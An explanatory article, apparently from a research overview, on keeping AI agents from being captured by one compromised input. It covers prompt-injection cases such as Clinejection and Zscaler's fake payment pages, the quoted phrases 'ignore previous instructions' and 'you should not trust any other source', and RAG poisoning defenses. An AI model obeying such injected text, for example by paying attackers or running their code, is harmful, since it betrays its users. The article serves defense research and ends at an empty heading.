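# Designing agents that no single compromised input source can capture

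## How one bad input can take over an agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as searching the web, sending email, running code or making payments. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps information from one turn to the next, makes multi-step plans and may exchange messages with other agents.

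Much of the information an agent acts on comes from people whom neither the user nor the developer controls. A source, or channel, is any route by which information reaches the agent, such as a document, a tool, a sensor or another agent. An attacker who controls one source can sometimes decide what the agent does. Researchers have proposed several quite different defenses, which share the design principle that no single source should be able to decide the agent's action.

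### How inputs reach the model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and produces more tokens. Surrounding software, which developers call the harness, builds the model's input and carries out the actions it requests. At the start of a task, the harness joins the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into one text. The model responds, perhaps with a request to search the web. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the task ends, and by then the text may contain a dozen web pages, several emails and only a line or two from the user.

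The model processes all of this as one sequence. The harness usually puts markers around each piece showing its source, and some developers train their models to rank the developer's instructions above those of users and third parties. But the markers are only more tokens, and the ranking is a tendency the model has learned from examples, which nothing enforces. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command, but agents have no equivalent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that many applications combine instructions and outside data "in a single natural-language context", with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

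In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in material that the agent reads, so that the agent obeys the text as an instruction. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text comes from a web page, an email or another outside source rather than from the person typing to the model.

### Four kinds of source

Many agents look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds the best few to the model's input. If outsiders can add to the collection, an attacker can plant a poisoned document, written so that the search returns it and it misleads the model. For example, an attacker might add a page to a company's shared wiki with the wrong bank details for a supplier. Chu describes a longer-lasting effect, in which a retrieved document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and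 changes its behavior in an unrelated session weeks later.

An agent also reads whatever its tools return. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The user asked only for help with the mail, and the email tool worked as intended.

Larger systems divide work among several agents, and each agent takes the others' messages as input. For example, one agent might vet suppliers while another places orders. An attacker who compromises the vetting agent can steer purchases without attacking the purchasing agent directly.

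Agents that control physical equipment depend on sensors. A heating agent whose only thermometer reads 5°C will heat a warm building, whether the thermometer is broken or someone has tampered with it. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX similarly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor.

### Orders and false facts

A source can do harm by giving orders that the agent obeys, or by supplying false facts that the agent believes.

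An instruction hidden in an input can change an agent's task. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) summarizes a case that the firm Forever Security reported in October 2026. Someone had planted a file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. In the firm's own tests, similar files hijacked two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

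A false fact can mislead an agent without changing its task. For example, the agent might still pay an invoice, as the user asked, but into the wrong account. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) discusses research that traced such installs to coding agents. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them do not question the documents either. An attacker who could alter the documentation would not need to give the agent any instructions.

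Injected orders and false data require different defenses. Orders to the agent don't belong in a web page or a supplier's email, so a defense can prevent untrusted text from influencing which steps the agent takes. But a false bank account number looks just like a true one, and the agent can detect it only by checking other evidence.

Fixing the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text protects against orders in that text, because they cannot add a step, but a false number can still enter a step already in the plan. Checking what led to an action just before running it also mainly targets orders. Redundant sensors address false facts, because a temperature reading cannot contain an instruction, although a camera image can if it shows a written sign. Training a model not to rely on one input also helps mostly with false facts. Answering from each document separately and then voting can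 limit both kinds of harm, because an attacker who writes one document can change only one vote. Weighting sources by trust can also reduce both if the weights are right. Limits on what one peer agent may change can reduce both as well, although the danger with peers includes a compromised one persuading the others of a wrong answer.

### Attacks on deployed agents in 2026

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with millions of installs, set up an agent to sort the problem reports ("issues") filed on the project's public page. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and had permission to run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that the software running the agent copied each issue's title into the model's prompt, so anyone with a free account could write a title that made the agent run their code. This worked on every attempt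 in Khan's tests on a copy of the project. An attacker could then tamper with files that the agent's environment shared with the nightly release process, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and went public on February 9, after several attempts to reach the company. Cline then removed the agent and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On February 17 an unknown person used that token to publish an unauthorized version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported roughly 4,000 downloads in about eight hours and quoted a researcher who rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious. It is less certain how the token leaked. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared files between January 31 and February 3,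 and considered the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path", but could not confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise lists the injection as reported rather than established. Whether or not the token leaked this way, for seven weeks a stranger could use one line of text to take over an agent with a path to the release system.

A second report, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, covers two active campaigns that the security company found targeting AI agents on the open web. In one, the attackers built a fake documentation page for a software library and pushed it up the search rankings. Hidden text on the page combined a false claim, that a programming error came from a missing license, with an instruction to buy the license for $3 through a payment link. Zscaler built its own agent with a payment tool that had no spending limit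 but moved no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them made the payment.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented the fake site as the authoritative one. Zscaler asked each model which sites it could trust, and varied the other information the model was given. When the inputs included the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without it, two did: Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given only the fake page, and GPT-5.4 when given the fake page together with other web sources. These are single failures by models that are no longer their makers' best, and Zscaler did not identify any real agent that either campaign had deceived. Still, one genuine source that bore directly on the question was enough to defeat the attack in every model, and GPT-5.4's error suggests that extra pages do little good if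 none of them answers the question.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. Two further data sources brought the total to about 15,300 injections. Many were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated reuse, and 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data. On a single site, 540 pages used a template that called the page authoritative and included the instruction "you should not trust any other source", an attempt to make the reader disregard all other evidence.

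When 13 models processed web pages containing injections, they complied in at most 8% of trials. The highest rate was for smaller models reading plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The tests involved only summarizing, with no payments or code. Even low rates also leave a substantial risk for an agent that reads a lot. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 1%, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

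Google scanned several snapshots of the public web in a similar way. It found little sophistication in the injections, but the number of malicious ones rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both studies began by searching for telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they could count only instructions in familiar wording. This method can't count false facts, because a page with a wrong account number contains no phrase to search for.

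### Capture and the corruption budget

A source can capture an agent if whoever controls that source can make the agent take an action they choose, whatever the other sources contain. Formally, suppose an agent with a fixed request from its user receives inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from n sources and takes the action A(x₁, …, xₙ). Source i can capture the agent if, for an action a that the attacker chooses and any inputs from the other sources, the attacker can find an input xᵢ that makes A(x₁, …, xₙ) = a. Because language models are partly random, experiments usually report an attack success rate instead, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output or action.

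An input source captures an agent when whoever controls that source can decide what the agent does, rather than merely influence it. Consider an agent that pays an invoice only if at least two of three records confirm the account number. If two honest records agree, a compromised third record cannot change the outcome. If the honest records disagree, an attacker who controls the third can decide whether the invoice is paid. The protection therefore works only when the honest sources agree. When a task relies on a single source, such as summarizing one email, there are no other sources to override it.

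The corruption budget is the number of sources we assume the attacker controls. A defense with a budget of k must hold whichever k sources the attacker picks, because the defender does not know in advance which ones are bad. The principle that no single compromised source can capture the agent corresponds to a budget of one. This principle does not cover the user and the developer, whose instructions are supposed to decide what the agent does.

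Whether an attacker controls only one source depends on how sources are counted. The 540 pages with the "do not trust" template are 540 sources if each page counts as one, but a single source if each site does. The attacker behind the payment scam Zscaler reported ran ten code repositories that linked to similar websites. An agent that treated each page as an independent source would have faced more compromised sources than its designers planned for.

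### Detection and damage limitation

A defense against capture has to work even when a bad input reaches the model. This aim is easy to confuse with detection, which tries to remove bad inputs before the model reads them, usually with a classifier trained on known attacks. Detection can be useful, but it misses some attacks and flags some harmless text. Of the 27,860 keyword matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in the web crawl, only 43% were real injections; many of the rest were tutorials and articles about the subject. A classifier can do better than a keyword list, but an attacker can reword an instruction until it passes, and a well-made false fact contains nothing for the classifier to detect. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

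The second aim is to limit the damage after capture. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, and repeats a rule of thumb that no high-risk agent should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Khan similarly advised Cline to let the issue-sorting agent read files and make a few necessary calls, but to remove its ability to run commands. That would have blocked the path to the release credentials, though a stranger could still have used an issue title to control what the agent wrote about the issue.

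## Measuring how far a decision depends on one source

Capture is a yes-or-no property, but many sources sway a decision without controlling it. Influence is how much a decision changes when one source changes. An engineer can measure it by deleting or rewriting the source, and the same source can appear influential in one test but not in the other. A third measure, from statistics, is the breakdown point, the number of bad inputs needed to ruin a result.

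### Removing a source

Removal influence is the change in a decision's probability when the agent decides without one of its sources. Let p(a | x₁, …, xₙ) be the probability that the agent takes action a after reading all n inputs. The removal influence of source i on that action is

Rᵢ(a) = p(a | x₁, …, xₙ) − p(a | the same inputs without xᵢ).

Suppose an agent pays an invoice with probability 0.9 after reading a supplier's email and 0.3 without it. The email's removal influence on the payment is the difference, 0.6.

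Researchers usually subtract the logarithms of the probabilities instead. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent's tool calls, in a check that runs just before the call. In the invoice example, the result is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. This method measures the ratio between the probabilities, so it can make a small effect look large. A source that raises an action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 4.6, although the action remains very unlikely.

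The test needs one run of the model with every source included and one more with each source deleted, as *AttriBoT* (2024) points out, so an agent with 50 documents needs 51 runs. *ContextCite* (2024) needs fewer runs because it deletes random groups of sources and estimates each source's contribution from the results. With 32 runs, it matched or beat one-at-a-time deletion across the models and datasets tested.

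The user's request and the only document that contains the account number should both have high scores, so a high score is not a sign of an attack.

A low score is harder to interpret, because another source may contain the same information. Yuan, Yao and colleagues tested this in *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), using questions about long documents in which a fact appeared more than once. When they covered the passage that the benchmark listed as the evidence, 76–94% of the correct answers from four models stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, only 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the correct answers, covering one passage therefore failed to reveal a dependence on the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model from a selected set of questions, but the effect appeared in all four models.

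The same thing happens with teams of agents. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing an agent that has a clone changes little, because the clone still does the same work. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that deliberately gives exact duplicates zero, so that repetition doesn't look like extra support. This is sensible for explaining an answer but can mislead for security, since an attacker who wrote both copies would control the fact while each copy scored zero. Deleting all the copies together, as Yuan and colleagues did, would reveal the dependence.

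### Rewriting a source

Replacement influence is the largest change an attacker can cause by rewriting a source while the others stay the same:

Suppose an agent receives inputs x₁, …, xₙ from n sources and takes action a with probability p(a | x₁, …, xₙ). The action's dependence on source i, written Sᵢ(a), is the largest absolute change in that probability that any replacement input x′ from source i could cause while the other inputs stay fixed: Sᵢ(a) = max over x′ of | p(a | x′ in place of xᵢ) − p(a | x₁, …, xₙ) |.

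When the output is a number rather than an action, the same definition applies to the change in the number.

Suppose a heating agent has three thermometers in one room. Their true readings are 5.0, 5.2 and 5.1°C, and an attacker controls the third. The agent could use the mean of the readings or their median, which is the middle value.

| Third reading | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (true) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
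| Missing | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 74 (false) | 28.1 | 5.2 |

An attacker who controls one of three readings can set their mean to any target T, whatever the honest readings are. If the two honest readings add up to 10.2, the attacker sends 3T − 10.2. To make the agent estimate the room's temperature as 20°C, the attacker sends 49.8.

If two honest thermometers read 5.0°C and 5.2°C and an attacker controls a third, the median of the three stays between the two honest readings. A false value above 5.2 makes the median 5.2, and a false value below 5.0 makes it 5.0. The attacker can still choose any result within that range, so if the heating switches on below 5.1°C, the attacker decides whether it does. The range is much wider when the honest thermometers disagree more, for example when they read 5°C and 30°C.

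The table also shows why removal influence can be small while replacement influence is large. Deleting the third reading leaves the mean unchanged at 5.1, so its removal influence is zero. But replacing it can move the mean by any amount, so its replacement influence has no limit. A newsletter in an agent's inbox may be similar. Deleting it changes nothing because it is irrelevant to the user's request, but an attacker who rewrites it can add an instruction to forward the user's mail.

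Surviving the loss of a source does not show that a system would survive its corruption. Unplugging a sensor tests how the system handles missing readings, which software can detect and work around, but a compromised sensor keeps sending readings that look normal. Surviving corruption is better evidence that the system would survive loss. If the system treats a blank input as a missing one, an attacker can imitate the loss of a source by sending a blank, so the source's replacement influence is at least as large as its removal influence.

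Accuracy on honest data also doesn't show how far a model depends on one source. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, give an example with two sources that both report a shared quantity, along with information of their own. A model can divide the weight it gives the shared quantity between the sources in any way and still predict perfectly from clean data. Suppose the total weight is 10. On clean data, a model that puts 9.9 on the first source and 0.1 on the second is as accurate as one that puts 5 on each. But if the first source misreports the shared quantity by one unit, the first model's prediction moves by 9.9 and the second's by 5.

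Replacement influence is harder to measure than removal influence, because nobody can try every possible text. A successful attack proves that the influence is at least that large, but a failed one rules out only that attack. Zscaler's test with the fake DeBank site had this limitation. It also showed that influence depends on the other inputs, since the real site's presence was enough to make the attack fail. An upper bound requires a proof about how the system combines its inputs, such as the argument above for the median.

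### The breakdown point

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in 1968. In the version for a fixed number of inputs, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, take from earlier work by David Donoho and Peter Huber, it is

(1/n) × the smallest k for which changing k of the n inputs can move the result arbitrarily far.

One bad reading out of n can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. For the median, *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. With two thermometers this is 1/2, so an attacker still needs only one, because the median of two readings is their mean. Adding a third thermometer does protect the median, since the breakdown point rises to 2/3 and the attacker needs two.

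No rule can do better than the median if adding any amount to every reading adds the same amount to the rule's result. Davies and Gather show why with six readings: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three numbers plus a large amount λ. An attacker could have produced these by raising three of six low readings or by lowering three of six high ones. The rule must return the same result in both cases because the six numbers are the same, and that result cannot be close to both sets of true readings.

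The breakdown point measures only resistance to unlimited damage, which is a serious gap for agents. Suppose the heating software limits every reading to between 0 and 30°C. The mean must then stay within that range, so by the formal definition it cannot break down even if an attacker controls every sensor. But a single false reading of 30°C raises the mean from 5.1 to 13.4°C, which may be enough to turn off the heating.

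An agent that chooses from a list of actions raises a similar problem, since no action is infinitely far from another. In their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"*, Davies and Gather discuss a proposal to count a result as broken down when bad inputs drive it to a value that no longer depends on the good ones. They reject its supporters' formal definition, but the idea is close to that of capturing an agent. For an agent, the useful measure is the number of sources an attacker must compromise to force an action of their choice. That number is two for the agent that needs two of three records to confirm an account number, as long as the honest records agree.

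These calculations assume that all the inputs measure the same thing. When sensors measure different things, engineers must also check that the uncompromised ones can still determine the answer, a condition called sparse observability.

### Attention weights and a model's own account

Deleting sources one at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for faster ways to estimate influence, including in robot training. One candidate is attention, the numerical weights a language model gives to earlier tokens as it processes each new one. These weights determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token. A high weight on a document does not necessarily mean that the document drove the decision.

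Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with the effects of deleting words, using models that classified text and answered questions. The average agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they are unrelated. They could often find very different weights that produced almost the same prediction. Their main tests used an older kind of network than today's language models, and agreement was higher in a simpler network. Other researchers replied that the results did not rule out attention having some explanatory role.

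More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised small language models' attention weights on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16–24%. The change had no effect on two models' predictions, showed signs of harming a third's, and had mixed effects on a fourth's that roughly canceled out. The researchers confirmed the added attention only over short distances, so the null results over longer distances are less certain.

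Attention weights contain some information about influence. A model computes many sets of them in parallel, each in a component called a head. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that averaging the weights across heads worked poorly for some models. They then deleted random parts of the input in 2,000 training examples and learned which heads best predicted the effects. These scores were about as accurate as running many deletions on each new example, and took much less computation. But like deletion itself, the method estimates the effect of removing a source, so a harmless newsletter would get a low score however much damage a rewritten version could do.

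Another option that takes little compute is to ask the model what it used, but its answer can be wrong. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from the text that four open models had written while reasoning, and kept the cases where the deletion changed the model's next word. They then asked the same model whether deleting the word would make a difference. Depending on the model and the task, it wrongly answered no in 10.7% to 79.7% of cases. When they deleted words from the question instead and measured the effect on the whole response, the models wrongly answered no for 9.1% to 68.0% of the substantial effects. The larger model in each family was often no better than the smaller one.

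Human reviewers examined 150 of the words whose effect one model had denied, and judged 87% of them unnecessary to the reasoning. The model's answers may therefore reflect which words should matter rather than which did. Jiang and colleagues studied single words and fairly small models, so the error rates may not apply to whole documents or to the strongest agents. Explanations are even more doubtful during an attack, because the attacker's text can shape the explanation as well as the action. Kim and colleagues observe that the reasoning an agent writes before a malicious tool call typically justifies the call. Their defense deletes that reasoning before the agent tries again.

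### When the lone source is right

A rule can resist every attack by ignoring its inputs. A program that always reports 20°C has a breakdown point of 1, but it doesn't measure temperature. The median of three has a milder version of this fault. If the reading of 74 is correct because a fire has started next to that sensor, the median is still 5.2. The software receives the same three numbers whether the reading is false or there is a fire, so it can't ignore a false reading of 74 without also ignoring a real fire.

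The same problem arises with documents. Suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to install version 2.3 of a software library. It finds four articles from last year that recommend this version and a notice from this morning warning that someone has since tampered with it. A majority vote favors installing by four to one. Following that vote would install malicious code if the notice is correct, but would be the right choice if an attacker planted the notice.

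Counting votes is a mistake here because the articles are out of date. Their authors wrote before the alleged tampering and would have written the same thing whether or not it was going to happen, so their agreement is no evidence against the warning. Suppose that 1% of such versions turn out to be compromised, that a notice like this appears for 90% of compromised versions, and that a false one appears for 5% of sound versions. The probability that the version is compromised is then

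(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

If installing a compromised version would cost $50,000, the expected loss is about $7,700. If waiting a day costs $1,000, the agent should wait, even though the warning is probably false. Without the notice, the expected loss would have been about $500 and the agent should have gone ahead.

A designer can reflect this by letting one source stop an action but not start one. The notice then strongly influences whether the agent waits, but cannot make it install anything. However, an attacker can now cause delays, which is dangerous if the new version fixes a security flaw. False warnings also become more common once attackers learn that one is enough to cause a delay. If they appeared for half of all sound versions, the probability of tampering after a warning would fall to 1.8%, the expected loss would fall to about $900, and the agent would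 do better to ignore the notice. The wait is most useful if the agent spends it getting evidence that whoever wrote the notice cannot control, for example by asking the library's maintainers directly.

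## Answering from each document separately and then voting

Suppose an agent retrieves nine documents, answers the question once from each, and takes the most common answer. An attacker who planted one of the documents then controls one vote in nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a defense called RobustRAG on this method, which it calls isolate-then-aggregate, and proves limits on what an attacker can do to it.

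### Isolating the passages

RobustRAG retrieves k passages, ten by default. It calls the model once per passage, with the question and only that passage, rather than joining the passages into a single input. It instructs the model to reply "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information, then drops those replies and combines the rest.

The model has to read each passage separately before the vote. If it read all ten together and then answered ten times, one planted passage could sway all ten answers and decide the vote. With one passage per call, a planted passage can spoil only its own answer, whether it contains an instruction or a false fact.

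The extra calls are short, so they add less time than one might expect. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

### How large a lead the winner needs

Votes are easiest to count when the answers come from a short fixed list, as in a multiple-choice test. Suppose the leading answer has a votes, the runner-up has b, and the attacker can rewrite k' of the passages. Each rewritten passage can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up. In the worst case the leader ends with a − k' votes and the runner-up with b + k', so the leader is sure to win if

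a − k' > b + k', or equivalently a − b > 2k'.

If an answer leads by six votes to three, one rewritten passage can narrow the result to 5–4 at worst, and the answer still wins. Two can reverse it to 4–5, so the guarantee covers only one bad passage.

This is a certificate in the sense of certified robustness, a proof that the output cannot change while the attacker stays within the corruption budget. It holds whatever the attacker writes, so knowing how the defense works does not help the attacker. But it guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if six honest pages repeat the same mistake, the certificate applies to the wrong answer.

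The argument also works in reverse for an agent that sees the votes only after a possible attack. If the lead it observes is greater than 2k', undoing k' rewrites could not change the winner. An agent that allows for one bad passage could therefore act on a lead of three or more and look for more evidence when the lead is smaller.

Xiang and colleagues mostly study an attacker who adds passages instead of rewriting them. The k' new passages push the k' lowest-ranked ones out of the results and leave the others unchanged. The attacker can only add votes to those from the remaining passages, so the leader needs a lead of more than k' among them to be safe. In the example of six against three, whether two added passages can succeed depends on which passages they displace. If both displaced passages supported the runner-up, the honest votes are 6–1 and the leader is safe, but if both supported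 the leader, the honest votes are 4–3 and the attacker can win.

Rewriting a passage is a stronger attack than adding one because the attacker can choose to corrupt the most useful passages. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the proof shows the answer stays correct. On multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 71% against one added passage and 59% against one rewritten passage. It remained above 50% with three added passages out of ten.

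### Combining free-form answers

Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can combine such answers by keywords or by next-token probabilities.

The keyword version extracts keywords and short phrases from each answer, counting each at most once per answer. It keeps those that appear in enough answers, and the model answers the question again using only these keywords. For short answers, the threshold is 3 or 20% of the number of answers, whichever is lower, so when all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in two of them. If an attacker planted one of the ten passages, a keyword found in two answers from the other nine is always kept, and a keyword found only in the answer from the planted passage never is. But if a keyword appears in exactly one of the other nine answers,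 the attacker can get it kept by making the answer from the planted passage include it too.

In the other version, the model predicts each next token separately from each passage, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one added passage can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1. If the honest passages give a token a larger lead than that, the attacker's passage cannot change which token is chosen.

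In a longer text, the top choice for some tokens will be only slightly ahead of the runner-up. RobustRAG fills in those tokens with whatever the model would write without any documents. This makes the text easier to certify but gives up much of the benefit of retrieval. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote short biographies with no attack, the most robust setting scored 63 out of 100, compared with 78 for ordinary retrieval and 59 for the model without documents.

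### Why certified accuracy is so much lower

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version with Mistral-7B answered 71% of questions correctly when no passage was compromised. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly, so the defense did not reduce accuracy. But the certified accuracy against one added passage was only 38%.

A question can count toward the 71% but not the 38% either because so few passages contain the answer that one planted passage could overturn it, or because the answer is safe but the method cannot prove it. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords that the attacker could cause to survive, and have the model answer from each set. The question counts toward the 38% only if every answer is correct. If more than 15 keywords are in doubt, there are too many sets to check, and the question counts as a failure.

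When the same kind of question came with a list of possible answers, clean accuracy was 81% and certified accuracy was 71%. The gap shrank from 33 percentage points to 10, which suggests that much of the larger gap came from combining free-form text. This is encouraging for agents that choose from a few actions, such as paying an invoice or holding it, although the experiments covered only question answering and biographies.

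Xiang and colleagues also ran two real attacks, a prompt injection and PoisonedRAG, which plants documents that argue for a wrong answer. Under each attack, the keyword version answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, and the attacker's answer appeared 15% of the time. Without the defense, accuracy fell to 5% under the injection and 16% under PoisonedRAG. The accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore lies between 38%, which the proof guarantees, and 72%. The test used 100 questions, and the models are several years old.

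### Finding a majority among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar numbers. Two defenses from 2026 look for a majority by comparing embeddings instead of answers, so the main model does not have to answer from every document.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. Each group becomes one point in the embedding space. PRA-RAG finds the smallest ball that is centered on one of these points and contains more than half of them, then gives the model a weighted average of the central group's three embeddings. One poisoned document appears in 21 of the 56 groups, which leaves a clean majority of 35. Two poisoned documents leave only 20 clean groups, so at these settings the method can tolerate only one. If all eight documents would otherwise give the same answer,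 a majority vote among them would tolerate three poisoned documents.

PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far an attack can move the center. The limit depends on a radius R, which is large enough that the ball of that radius around the original center still contains most of the points after any attack within the budget. The ball around the new center also contains most of the points and has a radius of at most R. The two balls must therefore share at least one point, so their centers are at most 2R apart. The faster approximation that Tan and colleagues use in practice has a limit of 3R.

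A bound on this distance would limit how much the answer can change only with a further proof that the model gives the same answer from every embedding within that distance, which Tan and colleagues do not provide. Two pages that differ only in a supplier's account number may have nearly identical embeddings but lead to different payments. Even the claim that the chosen group contains no poisoned document requires assuming that groups with a poisoned document lie well away from the clean ones.

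The measured bounds were also loose. The distance is an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and the average bound under attack ranged from 48 to 134 degrees. A smaller bound does not guarantee a safer answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, the PoisonedRAG attack never succeeded against Vicuna-7B, whose bound was about 107 degrees, but it succeeded 9% of the time against Qwen3-8B, whose bound was about 54 degrees. These angles are not strictly comparable, because different models have different embedding spaces.

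*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority to filter the documents before the main model reads them. A separate small model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the software records how each document changes that model's internal state. The software subtracts what the changes have in common and finds their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbors. The main model receives at most the five lowest-scoring documents out of ten and reads them together.

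Quan and colleagues prove that these five documents are all honest if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, the honest ones have similar effects on the small model, and every poisoned one differs in effect from every honest one by a wide enough margin. The proof does not guarantee a correct answer, since five honest documents may not contain it. The margin condition is also a weak point, because the attacker writes the poisoned text and can try to make its effect resemble that of an honest document.

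Two of Quan and colleagues' examples show that the scores do not measure truth or usefulness. One question asked at what age people can take money from an IRA, a type of US retirement account. An honest page that listed questions without answers scored 1.95, which put it further from the consensus than a planted page that scored 1.84. Another question asked which network broadcast a television episode, and the document with the best score described an educational video about teenage love. The filter still removed all the planted pages in both cases.

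Both teams compared their method with RobustRAG under the PoisonedRAG attack, and Tan and colleagues used the keyword version of RobustRAG. The table gives accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. The results are for Mistral-7B with one planted document among eight (Tan and colleagues) or ten (Quan and colleagues). Natural Questions and MS MARCO are sets of questions that people typed into search engines.

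| Questions | RobustRAG, tested by Tan and colleagues | PRA-RAG | RobustRAG, tested by Quan and colleagues | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 | 69 / 11 | 63 / 4 |
| MS MARCO | 66 / 12 | 63 / 1 | 87 / 3 | 77 / 5 |
| HotpotQA | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 | 57 / 30 | 63 / 9 |

The newer methods reduced attack success in five of the six comparisons, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers in five of the six. Which method is more accurate depends on the model. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was more accurate than RobustRAG on all three sets. Filtering can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy on MS MARCO from 86% to 72%.

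Quan and colleagues also tested RAGSentinel against attackers who knew how it works, and attack success on HotpotQA rose to as much as 11%. These attackers only chose the most promising of 50 ready-made documents. An attacker who repeatedly rewrote the text to imitate an honest document might succeed more often.

### Facts spread across documents, or found in only one

Reading documents separately fails when no single document answers the question. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the footballer Kasper Schmeichel. The question asks what title a football statistics organization gave his father in 1992. One honest passage reports that Peter Schmeichel won the title of World's Best Goalkeeper, and another identifies Kasper as his son, so the model needs both to answer. Each planted passage answers the question by itself with a false title, World's Best Defender.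 A model that reads the passages one at a time might reply "I don't know" to both honest ones, so a single planted passage could win by one vote to none.

The test results fit this explanation. Quan and colleagues planted one document using PoisonedRAG and found that the attack succeeded against RobustRAG 23–34% of the time on HotpotQA, depending on the model, and 3–18% on the other two datasets.

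For a question that needs several passages, Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting it into simpler questions and voting on the answers to each. RobustRAG can also put several passages in each call. On RealtimeQA, groups of three recovered the 7 percentage points of accuracy that the probability version had lost. But ten passages make only four such groups, and one planted passage can spoil a whole group. For an answer to survive one rewritten passage, at least three of the four groups must agree and none may disagree. The passages needed to answer the question must also land in the same group.

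A similar problem arises when a fact is so rare that only one honest document contains it, because a single planted document can then tie the vote. When only these two passages produce answers, RobustRAG's keyword threshold falls below one, so RobustRAG keeps the words of both answers and the model has to choose between them. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumber the malicious ones. A later method, ReliabilityRAG, gives reliable documents more weight, which can let a single good source prevail.

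Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that these limits make RobustRAG impractical. RobustRAG needs each good document to be enough to answer the question alone, and it needs the search to find many such documents. They say these conditions rarely hold. They do not measure how often, but the HotpotQA results support their criticism of the first condition.

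### Several planted documents

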